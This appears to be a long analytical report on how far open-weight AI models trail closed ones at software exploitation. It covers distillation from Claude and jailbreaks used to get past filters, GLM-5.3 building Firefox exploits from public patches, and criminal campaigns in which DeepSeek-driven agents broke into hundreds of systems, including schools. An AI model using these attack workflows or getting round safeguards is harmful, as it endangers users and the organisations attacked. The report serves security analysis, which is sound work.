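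A model can still learn a lot from text alone, which can include worked solutions, code, the order in which an agent calls its tools and what it does after an error. R1 was bad at this kind of work, and Anthropic's list suggests that developers went to Claude for it.

Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150–400 billion tokens, assuming each exchange averaged 10,000 to 25,000. That would be far more than the 20 billion the American open model Olmo 3 used in the stage of post-training where such data are most useful. If exchanges averaged only 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much to its V4 models. More text doesn't always help, because some teacher models' answers unexpectedly make a student model worse.

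Reasoning is harder to obtain because closed developers usually hide the chain of thought, and Lambert believes that answers without it are very hard to train on. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. A trace written after the fact may well leave out the false starts and corrections that are most useful for training a student model.

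Safeguards also limit copying. If a filter blocks a request for an exploit, the customer gets no answer to train on. Jailbreaks can recover some blocked answers, but collecting hundreds of thousands of them is harder than getting past a filter once.

Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that even a good set of copied answers is only a start, and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts. Copied answers can help a model get the first successes this training needs, which could matter for exploits. But Beren thinks first successes are rarely the main obstacle, and that it is harder to build varied practice tasks and a marking system the model can't cheat.

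A closed model can help with those too. Anthropic says that developers used Claude to grade answers, and that distillers also use its models to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks. Lambert doubts that the grading had much effect, because there were few samples and the best models cost too much to use as graders throughout training.

### Testing the idea on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

If Moonshot copied Claude, and Anthropic's filters blocked requests for exploits, Kimi K3 should be good at programming and bad at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as a possible explanation for the test results from Britain's AISI and America's CAISI. Both testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so they measured abilities that a distiller using the public service could hardly have accessed.

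Z.ai's published comparison in *GLM-5.3* shows the expected pattern, with Kimi K3 matching Fable 5 at command-line work but falling far behind at exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and Fable 5 scored 88.0%. Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 by about four points on CyberGym, which tests triggering known flaws, and by 46 points on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting them.

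But there is a simpler explanation for the same pattern. Kimi K3 may just have been several months behind in exploit writing, a skill that even the leading closed models had only recently acquired. In Lee and Brumley's tests that spring, GPT-5.5 didn't complete a single exploit, and a rival's filters can't plausibly explain that. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected another cause, that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities.

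Kimi K3's result on The Last Ones also fits the filter explanation poorly. Anthropic's filters should also block requests to break into a company network, yet Kimi K3 got much further on this test than GLM-5.2 and completed the attack once. Kimi K3 could have gained skill at coding and long tasks from answers the filters allowed. If so, filters keep out only some hacking skill, because copying can improve a model's hacking even if the teacher never answers a question about hacking.

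GLM-5.3 is the better evidence that some of the gains come from something other than copying. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled in two months on an unchanged base model, and ExploitBench tests the skill that filters should have made hardest to copy. Z.ai credits its training environments, which it says now "look less like coding exercises and more like real units of expert work", according to Constellation Research.

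But Z.ai's account doesn't rule out copying, and a company accused of copying has an obvious reason to stress its own work. GLM-5.3's post-training may have included fine-tuning on another model's answers, and the AI agents that built its environments might have run on closed models. GLM-5.3 also improved outside hacking, from 46.2% to 66.9% on the programming test DeepSWE and from 59.9% to 73.0% on the tool-use test Toolathlon. Those gains probably contributed to the exploits, and either practice or copied transcripts could have produced them.

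Graphistry's suggestion about GLM-5.2 is no easier to test. CAISI found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 and well below that of GPT-5.5, one of the models it was allegedly distilled from. If Z.ai did distill GPT-5.5, which had come out less than ten weeks earlier, most of GPT-5.5's hacking skill did not transfer. That would fit Kratsios's claim, in a White House memorandum described in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), that copied models don't reach the originals' full capability. But an independently trained model could have scored the same.

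Outperforming an alleged teacher doesn't prove that a model was developed independently of it, either. In *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, Lebovic (2026) cites GLM-5.1's hacking ability to argue against the memorandum, although others allege that Z.ai distilled the model from Opus 4.6. A small model trained on simulated terminals in 2025 also outperformed its teacher.

### Methods, computing power and staff

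Developers can also copy each other's methods without using each other's models. DeepSeek published the algorithm behind R1. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agentic tasks, then on general tasks. For hacking in particular, the *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's security laboratory generated security data and used them in further pre-training, then fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. With publications like these, a competitor doesn't have to find out what works by itself, but it still has to build the tasks and pay for the training.

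Computing power limits that training. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into generating attempts, which the model being trained has to make itself. Export controls restrict Chinese developers' supply of chips. If Kratsios's claim about the servers in Thailand is true, it could therefore explain as much about Kimi K3 as the claim about Fable. The two routes also overlap, because a Chinese developer that buys an answer from Claude is in effect using Anthropic's chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that one expensive query can supply reusable training material.

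Skilled staff matter as well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. It predicts that developers with less computing power will find it easier to reproduce innovations than to make them first. Lambert, however, judges from their publications that the leading Chinese laboratories have excellent reinforcement learning systems.

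With these other routes available, open-weight models would probably keep improving even if their developers lost access to closed ones. Developers could pay human experts for worked solutions, as American companies already do, or learn from open-weight models, which show their full reasoning and can be used without risk of a ban. Lambert also says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories most. Those would include Moonshot and Z.ai, which made the summer's best open-weight hacking models.

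No study appears to have separated the contributions of these routes, either for hacking or for general ability. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues propose ways to measure signs of distillation, including a model's confusion about its identity. Such signs can suggest that a model learned from Claude, but they can't show how many of its exploits came from Claude. To measure that, a developer would have to train two copies of one base model in the same environments, give only one of them a closed model's answers, and compare their hacking.

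OpenAI came closest in 2025, when it trained gpt-oss on successful hacking attempts by a precursor of o3. OpenAI had no filters or account bans to get around, yet the training brought no improvement. But gpt-oss was already almost as good as o3, so it may have had little left to learn from o3's precursor. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models of summer 2026 was far wider, so GLM-5.2 might gain much more from training on their attempts.

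## July 2025 to November 2026: working exploits and recorded attacks

Once the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were public, anyone could use its hacking skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that outsiders could turn that skill against software people actually use, which benchmark scores had not settled. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six successive releases of the Firefox browser. By then, attackers had also used DeepSeek's models in real campaigns, but with much more ordinary techniques.

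### The patch gap

Attackers can compare a program's code before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, then attack machines that still run the old version. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so fixes appear in the source code before users can install them. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to the flaws. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the median wait between the public fix and the release was 19 days for 18 Firefox patches from early 2026, which is fast for the software industry.

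Such gaps used to be fairly safe because few people could turn a patch into an exploit, and they needed weeks to do it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 patched flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

### GLM-5.3 against six Firefox releases

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this work alone. The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and only information that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and gave it no other help. The model had to tell security fixes from routine changes, decide which to use, and build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer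 and sent it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. A criminal could use the same method to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in.

GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took about 12. It compromised all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Z.ai had published the model's weights before the first of these came out, so GLM-5.3 can't have learned the attacks from its training data.

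The six-out-of-six result counts releases, so it doesn't show how often a single attempt works. The releases also weren't independent tests, because three were minor updates to the other three and the attacks on the most recent versions all needed the same second flaw. In those attacks, GLM-5.3 used the published fix to find a flaw that gave it some control over the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it away from the file. It got past them with the second flaw, which nobody had published and which it found again by itself in every attempt.

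That second discovery is more impressive than reading a patch, since no fix pointed to the flaw. Epoch AI told Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. According to Cornelißen, the researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks substantially harder, but don't know whether such attacks would still work.

The $1,000 figure also excludes what the researchers contributed. They spent more than $100,000 on computing for the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker would have to pay for some of that too, but could reuse the setup against later releases.

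A similar effort against Google's Chrome, also costing around $100,000, failed. GLM-5.3 had done well on ExploitBench, but that test covers only Chrome's V8 engine, and an attack on a Chrome user must also get through the browser's outer defences. Ament and colleagues warn that the failure doesn't show Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked any of this work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

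Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates, but a week is still several times longer than GLM-5.3 needed. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and not to publish several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. They are most worried about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

### The lag behind Mythos Preview

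Anthropic had published a related experiment with its closed model Mythos Preview on 8 June. Xiao and colleagues gave the model the 18 Firefox patches one at a time. For each patch, it had to make the old version crash and then turn the crash into an exploit that ran its own code. It caused crashes for 14 patches and produced eight exploits in about 12 hours in total, the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each.

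| | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Firefox's JavaScript engine, run separately | The whole browser |
| Choosing the flaw | Researchers supplied each patch | The model searched for fixes |
| Limit per attempt | 3 million tokens for each stage | 48 hours |
| Success | 8 of 18 patches | 6 of 6 releases |

The two success rates can't be compared directly. Epoch AI's task was harder in most respects, but GLM-5.3 needed only one usable route into each release, whereas Mythos Preview was scored on each patch separately. If a model has an independent one-in-ten chance of exploiting each fix, and a release has 20 fixes waiting, its chance of finding at least one usable fix is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. A model could therefore do well on Epoch AI's test and badly on Anthropic's.

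Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 143 days, or about 4.7 months, before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. By coincidence, the reports on the two experiments also came out 143 days apart. The model dates are a better measure of the lag, because a report's date depends on when somebody chose to run the test.

But the lag is 4.7 months only if Mythos Preview is the right model to compare with GLM-5.3. Opus 4.6, released in February, could already exploit one of the 18 patches. If Opus 4.6 could also do Epoch AI's task, the lag would be more than six months. However, GLM-5.3 may have gone beyond what Mythos Preview had demonstrated, because it attacked the whole browser, which Anthropic's test did not require. Giving both models the same task would settle this, but their similar scores on ExploitBench make a lag of about five months plausible.

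Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on Microsoft Windows, whose source code isn't public. The model used 21 patches to build eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Each exploit cost about $2,000. Epoch AI has not tried this with open-weight models.

### What it takes to run such a model

The strongest open-weight models are too large for a home computer. SecureWorld's *Alert* lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 has the same base model. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 744 gigabytes of memory, which requires ten processors with 80 gigabytes each.

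Few people own ten such processors, but anyone with a credit card can rent them. At $2 per processor-hour, ten would cost $960 for 48 hours, close to what Epoch AI paid per Firefox release. Rented machines usually have eight processors each, so the job might take two machines and cost about $1,500. This rough estimate suggests that a criminal group could afford to avoid sending its requests to any model provider.

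Using a hosted model is simpler still. Several companies sell access to GLM-5.3, and customers don't need the hardware or technical knowledge to run it themselves. Epoch AI's experience suggests that hosts don't always notice when someone is preparing an attack.

Smaller versions can run at home. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 160 gigabytes. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn estimates that suitable hardware costs $5,000 to $15,000. jyn also cites a test in which a graphics card costing about $6,000 produced around 20 tokens a second. At that speed, the model would write about 3.5 million tokens in 48 hours, enough for a long attempt at one target but not for hundreds of agents working at once.

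Flash's hacking ability is less certain. jyn had no benchmark results for it and guessed that it would score about the same as the full GLM-5.3 or slightly lower. Others have already published copies of Flash with the refusals removed, which jyn expects to be a little weaker than the original.

### Attacks and prototypes on record

Security researchers have documented several uses of open-weight models in malware and attacks since July 2025. In most of them, the model did work that the attacker could have done without it.

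| Case | Model | Reasoning model? | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No | Hugging Face's service |
| PromptLock, August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Yes | User's own machine |
| Villager, September 2025 | DeepSeek, version unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hermes Agent campaign, May 2026 | DeepSeek, version unclear | Unclear | DeepSeek's service |
| PaperCut campaign, August 2026 | DeepSeek, version unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

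Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found the LAMEHUG malware in emails to Ukrainian officials and linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28. The malware sent Qwen written descriptions of simple tasks, such as collecting information about the computer and copying documents, and ran the commands it got back. The model added no new ability, since APT28 could easily have written those commands itself, but leaving them out of the malware may have made it harder for security software to recognise.

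The security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware three weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss. PromptLock used the smaller gpt-oss model to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted files. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as an experiment. The experiment showed that a small reasoning model could write the scripts for such an attack, but it was not evidence that criminals were using one.

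Villager is a tool that connects DeepSeek's models to standard penetration-testing software. The security company Straiker traced it to a Chinese group called Cyberspike and counted about 10,000 downloads in two months. Legitimate testers can also use it, and downloads are not evidence of attacks.

In 2026 attackers began giving models more of the work. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, examined the activity of a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran DeepSeek in Hermes Agent, a free scaffold. In a session on 7 May, the agent looked for exposed systems, downloaded a public exploit and tried it. When that failed, it compared ten product families and chose a more widely used one. It found three vulnerable systems, but the exploit needed a form that worked without logging in, and none of them had one. Unit 42 recovered no human instructions after the first.

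DeepSeek saved the hacker time finding targets, but the agent did not break into anything. The hacker used conventional methods to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems.

The PaperCut campaign was far more damaging. PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August it published an advisory about two serious flaws. According to GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, a hacker who probably speaks Russian started work on them four days later, using a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The agents compared the old and new versions of the software, wrote exploits and tested them in a practice network. The first break-in at a real victim came just under four hours after the hacker started with an empty workspace. When the full campaign began the next morning, hundreds of agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

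GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised PaperCut systems at 395 organisations in 48 countries, and 204 of the systems were in education. The hacker gained full control of the wider network at only 12 organisations but had not yet followed up on many of the others, so these figures don't give a success rate. The agents also broke into systems in several of the 28 countries that the hacker had tried to exclude.

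Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* analyses files from the same campaign and finds no new hacking technique and no evidence that AI ran the attack alone. The files mention a user who made requests and interrupted long scans. The AI apparently reduced the labour. It helped to sort failed attacks by cause, correct the code and try again, and its notes let later sessions continue where earlier ones had stopped. One file sorts 291 failures into groups so that the next round could deal with each cause separately.

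GreyNoise had been watching the hacker's server attack other companies' products since early July, so the model probably helped someone who was already an attacker. It let the hacker exploit new flaws within days and attack hundreds of targets at once. Nobody has shown that this required an open-weight model, but the hacker chose one of DeepSeek's over OpenAI's models while using OpenAI's scaffold.

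In October, attackers moved even faster against PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Details of two critical flaws leaked before the fix was ready. Ezra and Zhang (2026) report in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out. Amazon's security chief blamed AI for making such exploits cheaper, but the speed alone doesn't show whether the attackers used a model, or which one.

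### Why the known cases undercount

OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had already disabled an account it linked to the hacker when Unit 42 contacted it. A developer has no such records when an attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines. Victims may find the commands an intruder ran, but they can rarely tell from these whether a person or a model wrote them.

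Both of the 2026 campaigns were discovered partly because of carelessness. Hermes Agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory, which exposed the whole operation, including the agent's own logs. The PaperCut hacker also left files on a server that anyone could read. Attackers who avoid such mistakes are missing from the record and are probably more skilled. Only one of the five cases in the table is known to have used a model on the user's own machine, and it was an academic experiment, although private use is one of the main attractions of open weights for criminals.

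The counts could also overstate AI's role, because security companies sell protection against AI attacks and have a reason to emphasize AI in an incident. Unit 42, for instance, calls autonomous attacks "operationally viable" based on a session that compromised nothing. But this bias affects how companies describe the cases they find and can't correct for the cases they never see.

### Is access to models what holds attackers back?

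Sceptics argue that attackers have rarely lacked the means to break in. Many organisations leave known flaws unpatched for months, stolen passwords are cheap, and an exploit is only one part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues accept that an exploit isn't enough, since an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch of Mythos Preview "a PR play" and pointed out that the company Aisle had reproduced some of the model's findings with older, cheaper public models. Restricting a closed model doesn't always keep people out. According to the same article, Bloomberg found that members of a private online group had got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced.

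The cases from 2025 support the sceptics, as does the case of the hacker who did better without DeepSeek. Aisle's result is weaker support because it concerns finding flaws, which older models could do fairly well. But in Lee and Brumley's spring tests, hardly any model except Mythos Preview could turn a flaw in V8 into a full exploit.

Ezra and Zhang, writing for the investment firm a16z, take the opposite view, that a shortage of people able to write exploits had protected everyone else. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders the question after a wave of critical flaws that people called "Black October". Lambert thinks AI's risks to security had started to become real, but sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

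Both sides may be right about different victims. Faster attackers change little for an organisation that takes six months to install a patch, because it was already exposed to attackers who needed six weeks to write an exploit. People who update promptly used to be much safer because the fix usually arrived before the exploit. They lose the most when an open-weight model can write a browser exploit in 12 hours, or when an attacker with a few hundred agents can break into schools five days after the advisory.

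## October to December 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro and the present size of the gap

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and had published its weights by 4 November. The model had become much better than Kimi K3 at exploiting software flaws, and Moonshot removed some security-related training data before the release to limit this. AISI reported on 8 December that the model performed about as well in its tests as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. The lag of four to five months is similar to the summer's, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, is far more capable than the summer's open-weight models.

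### What Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more compute used for post-training, mostly reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields at once. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%).

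*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up this training. The company traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data, which a model learns from between its initial training and post-training, and to some security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

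It then measured the effect with its own unpublished test. The model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The targets include the Linux kernel and Node.js, a system for running web servers, with their usual protections switched on. The model has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports Moonshot's scores for K3 and for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

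| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build (not released) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The test may have had as few as 21 tasks. All four percentages fit a test of that size, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved, though a larger test could also produce them. If there were only 21 tasks, the filter lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. The ten-task improvement over K3 would still be too large to attribute to chance.

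Taken at face value, the filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only a sixth of the unfiltered build's 57-point gain over K3. If the security data had been the main source of the skill, removing them should have erased far more of it. The filter may have missed a lot of relevant material, or the model may have learned to write exploits largely from ordinary programming, which also requires understanding how a program uses memory and trying again after an error.

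An attacker could make up most of the difference by trying again. If attempts were independent, a score of 81.0% in three attempts would imply a success rate of about 43% per attempt, compared with 54% for the unfiltered build. With a fourth attempt, the released model would reach 89%, almost the unfiltered build's score in three. Real attempts tend to fail in the same places, so closing the gap probably takes more than one extra attempt, but the additional attempts are unlikely to deter an attacker.

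According to Maier, Moonshot said it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot did not promise to make the model harmless, and its standard loosens over time, because each release of a closed model that is better at hacking allows a better open-weight model three months later.

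DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also outscored the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test, so even a much stricter filter would have done little to reduce the exploit-writing ability of the models people can download.

### Whether later training could restore it

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train the missing skill back into K3.1 Pro, but a well-equipped laboratory could probably do so without much difficulty. AISI's earlier work on filtering, which dealt with biology, found that models resist hostile fine-tuning well when they have never learned the dangerous material. But Moonshot made its cuts later in training. K3.1 Pro still solves four-fifths of the exploit tasks, so new training would add to a skill the model already has. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in two months through this kind of further training, without changing the base model.

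Extra training doesn't always work, as OpenAI found when it failed to improve gpt-oss with 264 hacking puzzles. Training Kimi K3.1 Pro would also be expensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists the weights at 8-bit precision, or one byte per parameter, so they take up about 2.8 terabytes. Holding them requires 35 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs several times as much memory as running the model. A criminal group would do better to spend the money on more attempts, or to use V4.1-Flash. A state might find the training worthwhile, though it would recover less than ten points.

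### AISI's test on better-defended networks

Moonshot's figures came from its own test, and outsiders can't check the filter's effect because the unfiltered build is private. AISI tested the released K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges with stronger security measures than its earlier ranges, and found it comparable to Mythos 5. No open-weight model had reached that level before. AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model, but says it represents the closed frontier of June 2026.

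Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, presumably Zero Energy, which AISI had called its hardest to date a week earlier. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI's earlier ranges contained a deliberate weak route for models to find, whereas any way into Zero Energy had to be one its builders had overlooked. The builders followed many standard defensive practices, and experts reviewed the design's security. The range has automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

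K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so an attacker could use it without modifying it. It might still refuse an openly criminal request, as GLM-5.2 usually did.

Mythos 5 came out in June, so the lag is about four months measured to K3.1 Pro's release in October, or about five measured to the release of its weights in November. The November date is more useful to defenders because Moonshot could monitor the model's users until then.

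Both figures assume that no closed model before June would have done as well on the new ranges. If Mythos Preview could have matched Mythos 5 on them, the lag, counted from 7 April, would be almost seven months. AISI concludes only that the gap has "broadly held" since July, when it estimated four to seven months.

Open-weight models may have progressed more on long attacks than that suggests. In AISI's July comparison, GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four months on short tasks and nearly seven on ranges. K3.1 Pro's gap of four or five months was measured only on ranges, where open-weight models had been weakest. But the ranges have changed since July, and three are too few to establish a trend.

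### Epoch AI's index

In October, Epoch AI published an estimate that looks less favourable to open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The hacking index is a specialised version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, its index of general ability. The statistical model resembles CAISI's item response theory, but Epoch AI fits it to scores on whole benchmarks instead of to individual tasks. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

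$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that CAISI uses, $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with ability.

The curve flattens near the top, so easy benchmarks don't separate strong models well. If $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$ rises from 0 to 1, the expected score rises from 50% to 73%. If it rises from 4 to 5, the score rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a few lucky answers could produce. Epoch AI says this happened in the spring, when people thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal after comparing them on benchmarks that both had nearly completed. Newer, harder tests revealed a large difference in exploit writing. Some of the confusion arose because testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

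Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the October estimate.

| Model | Announced or released | Hacking index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | By October 2026 | 171 |

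Mantell and Stewart describe GLM-5.3 as level with the closed models of "six to seven months ago", and they seem to be counting back from when they wrote, in October. Mythos Preview, the first model in the table to pass 160, was announced six and a half months before 23 October. But Z.ai had planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, 4.7 months after that announcement. Measured from the present, an open-weight model appears to fall further behind each week until the next one arrives, even though the time it took to catch up is fixed.

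Measured from release to release, the gap appears to be about five months or slightly less on both Epoch AI's scores and AISI's ranges. The agreement is encouraging because the two organisations used different tests and different models, but it is not very precise. Epoch AI warns that some of its scores are based on only a few tests, and a two-point error in GLM-5.3's score would be enough to put it level with GPT-5.5.

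The latest comparison of general ability is from May 2026. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

The conversion from points to months is rough. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and converting the gap at that rate would double the lag. Individual models also vary. In Epoch AI's list of general scores, Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 points, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score.

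The gaps of four months in general capability and six or seven in hacking don't establish that open-weight models are further behind in hacking. One figure is an average over the first months of 2026, and the other is a snapshot taken eight weeks after the weights of the leading open-weight model were due. When CAISI measured both gaps on one set of models in July, it found GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking and six in general capability.

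### Where the closed models are now

Closed models have meanwhile moved well beyond Mythos 5. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the hardest range in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so people using the public versions can't expect the same results.

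| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI and the security company SpecterOps had spent five months building the range, and AISI had expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%.

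The models also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Earlier models had mostly applied known techniques. This change matters more than the speed, because defenders can prepare for known techniques.

A setup mistake made the task easier. According to Thesis9, it gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after an initial break-in, though without any login details. The test therefore shows that they could move through a fairly well-secured network, but it is weaker evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. It also doesn't show whether a security team would have noticed them. However, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a range that models always solve can't measure how much more they could do.

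Other tests gave similar results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on the multi-stage attacks of CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks in the summer. On another set of challenges, finding new flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither it nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any at the top level. The difficulty grades are evidently rough, since GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

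SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench in OpenAI's tests. In August, GLM-5.3's 54.4% was a remarkable result for an open-weight model. The benchmark can still track how open-weight models catch up, but it can no longer measure progress by the best closed models.

OpenAI now rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical for hacking, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defines Critical as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. AISI thinks its own results support the rating. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it judged that every model it had tested was well below High, the level beneath Critical.

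The gap in what an ordinary attacker can use is smaller than the gap in these scores. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to jailbreak it for hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users, while anyone can use the weaker K3.1 Pro without approval.

### How skill can spread faster while the lag stays the same

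Let $C(t)$ be the ability of the best closed model at time $t$. If the best open-weight model always trails by $L$ months, its ability is

$$O(t) = C(t - L)$$

If $L$ is constant, open-weight models repeat the closed models' progress $L$ months later, including any sudden jumps. A constant $L$ does not limit how capable they can become.

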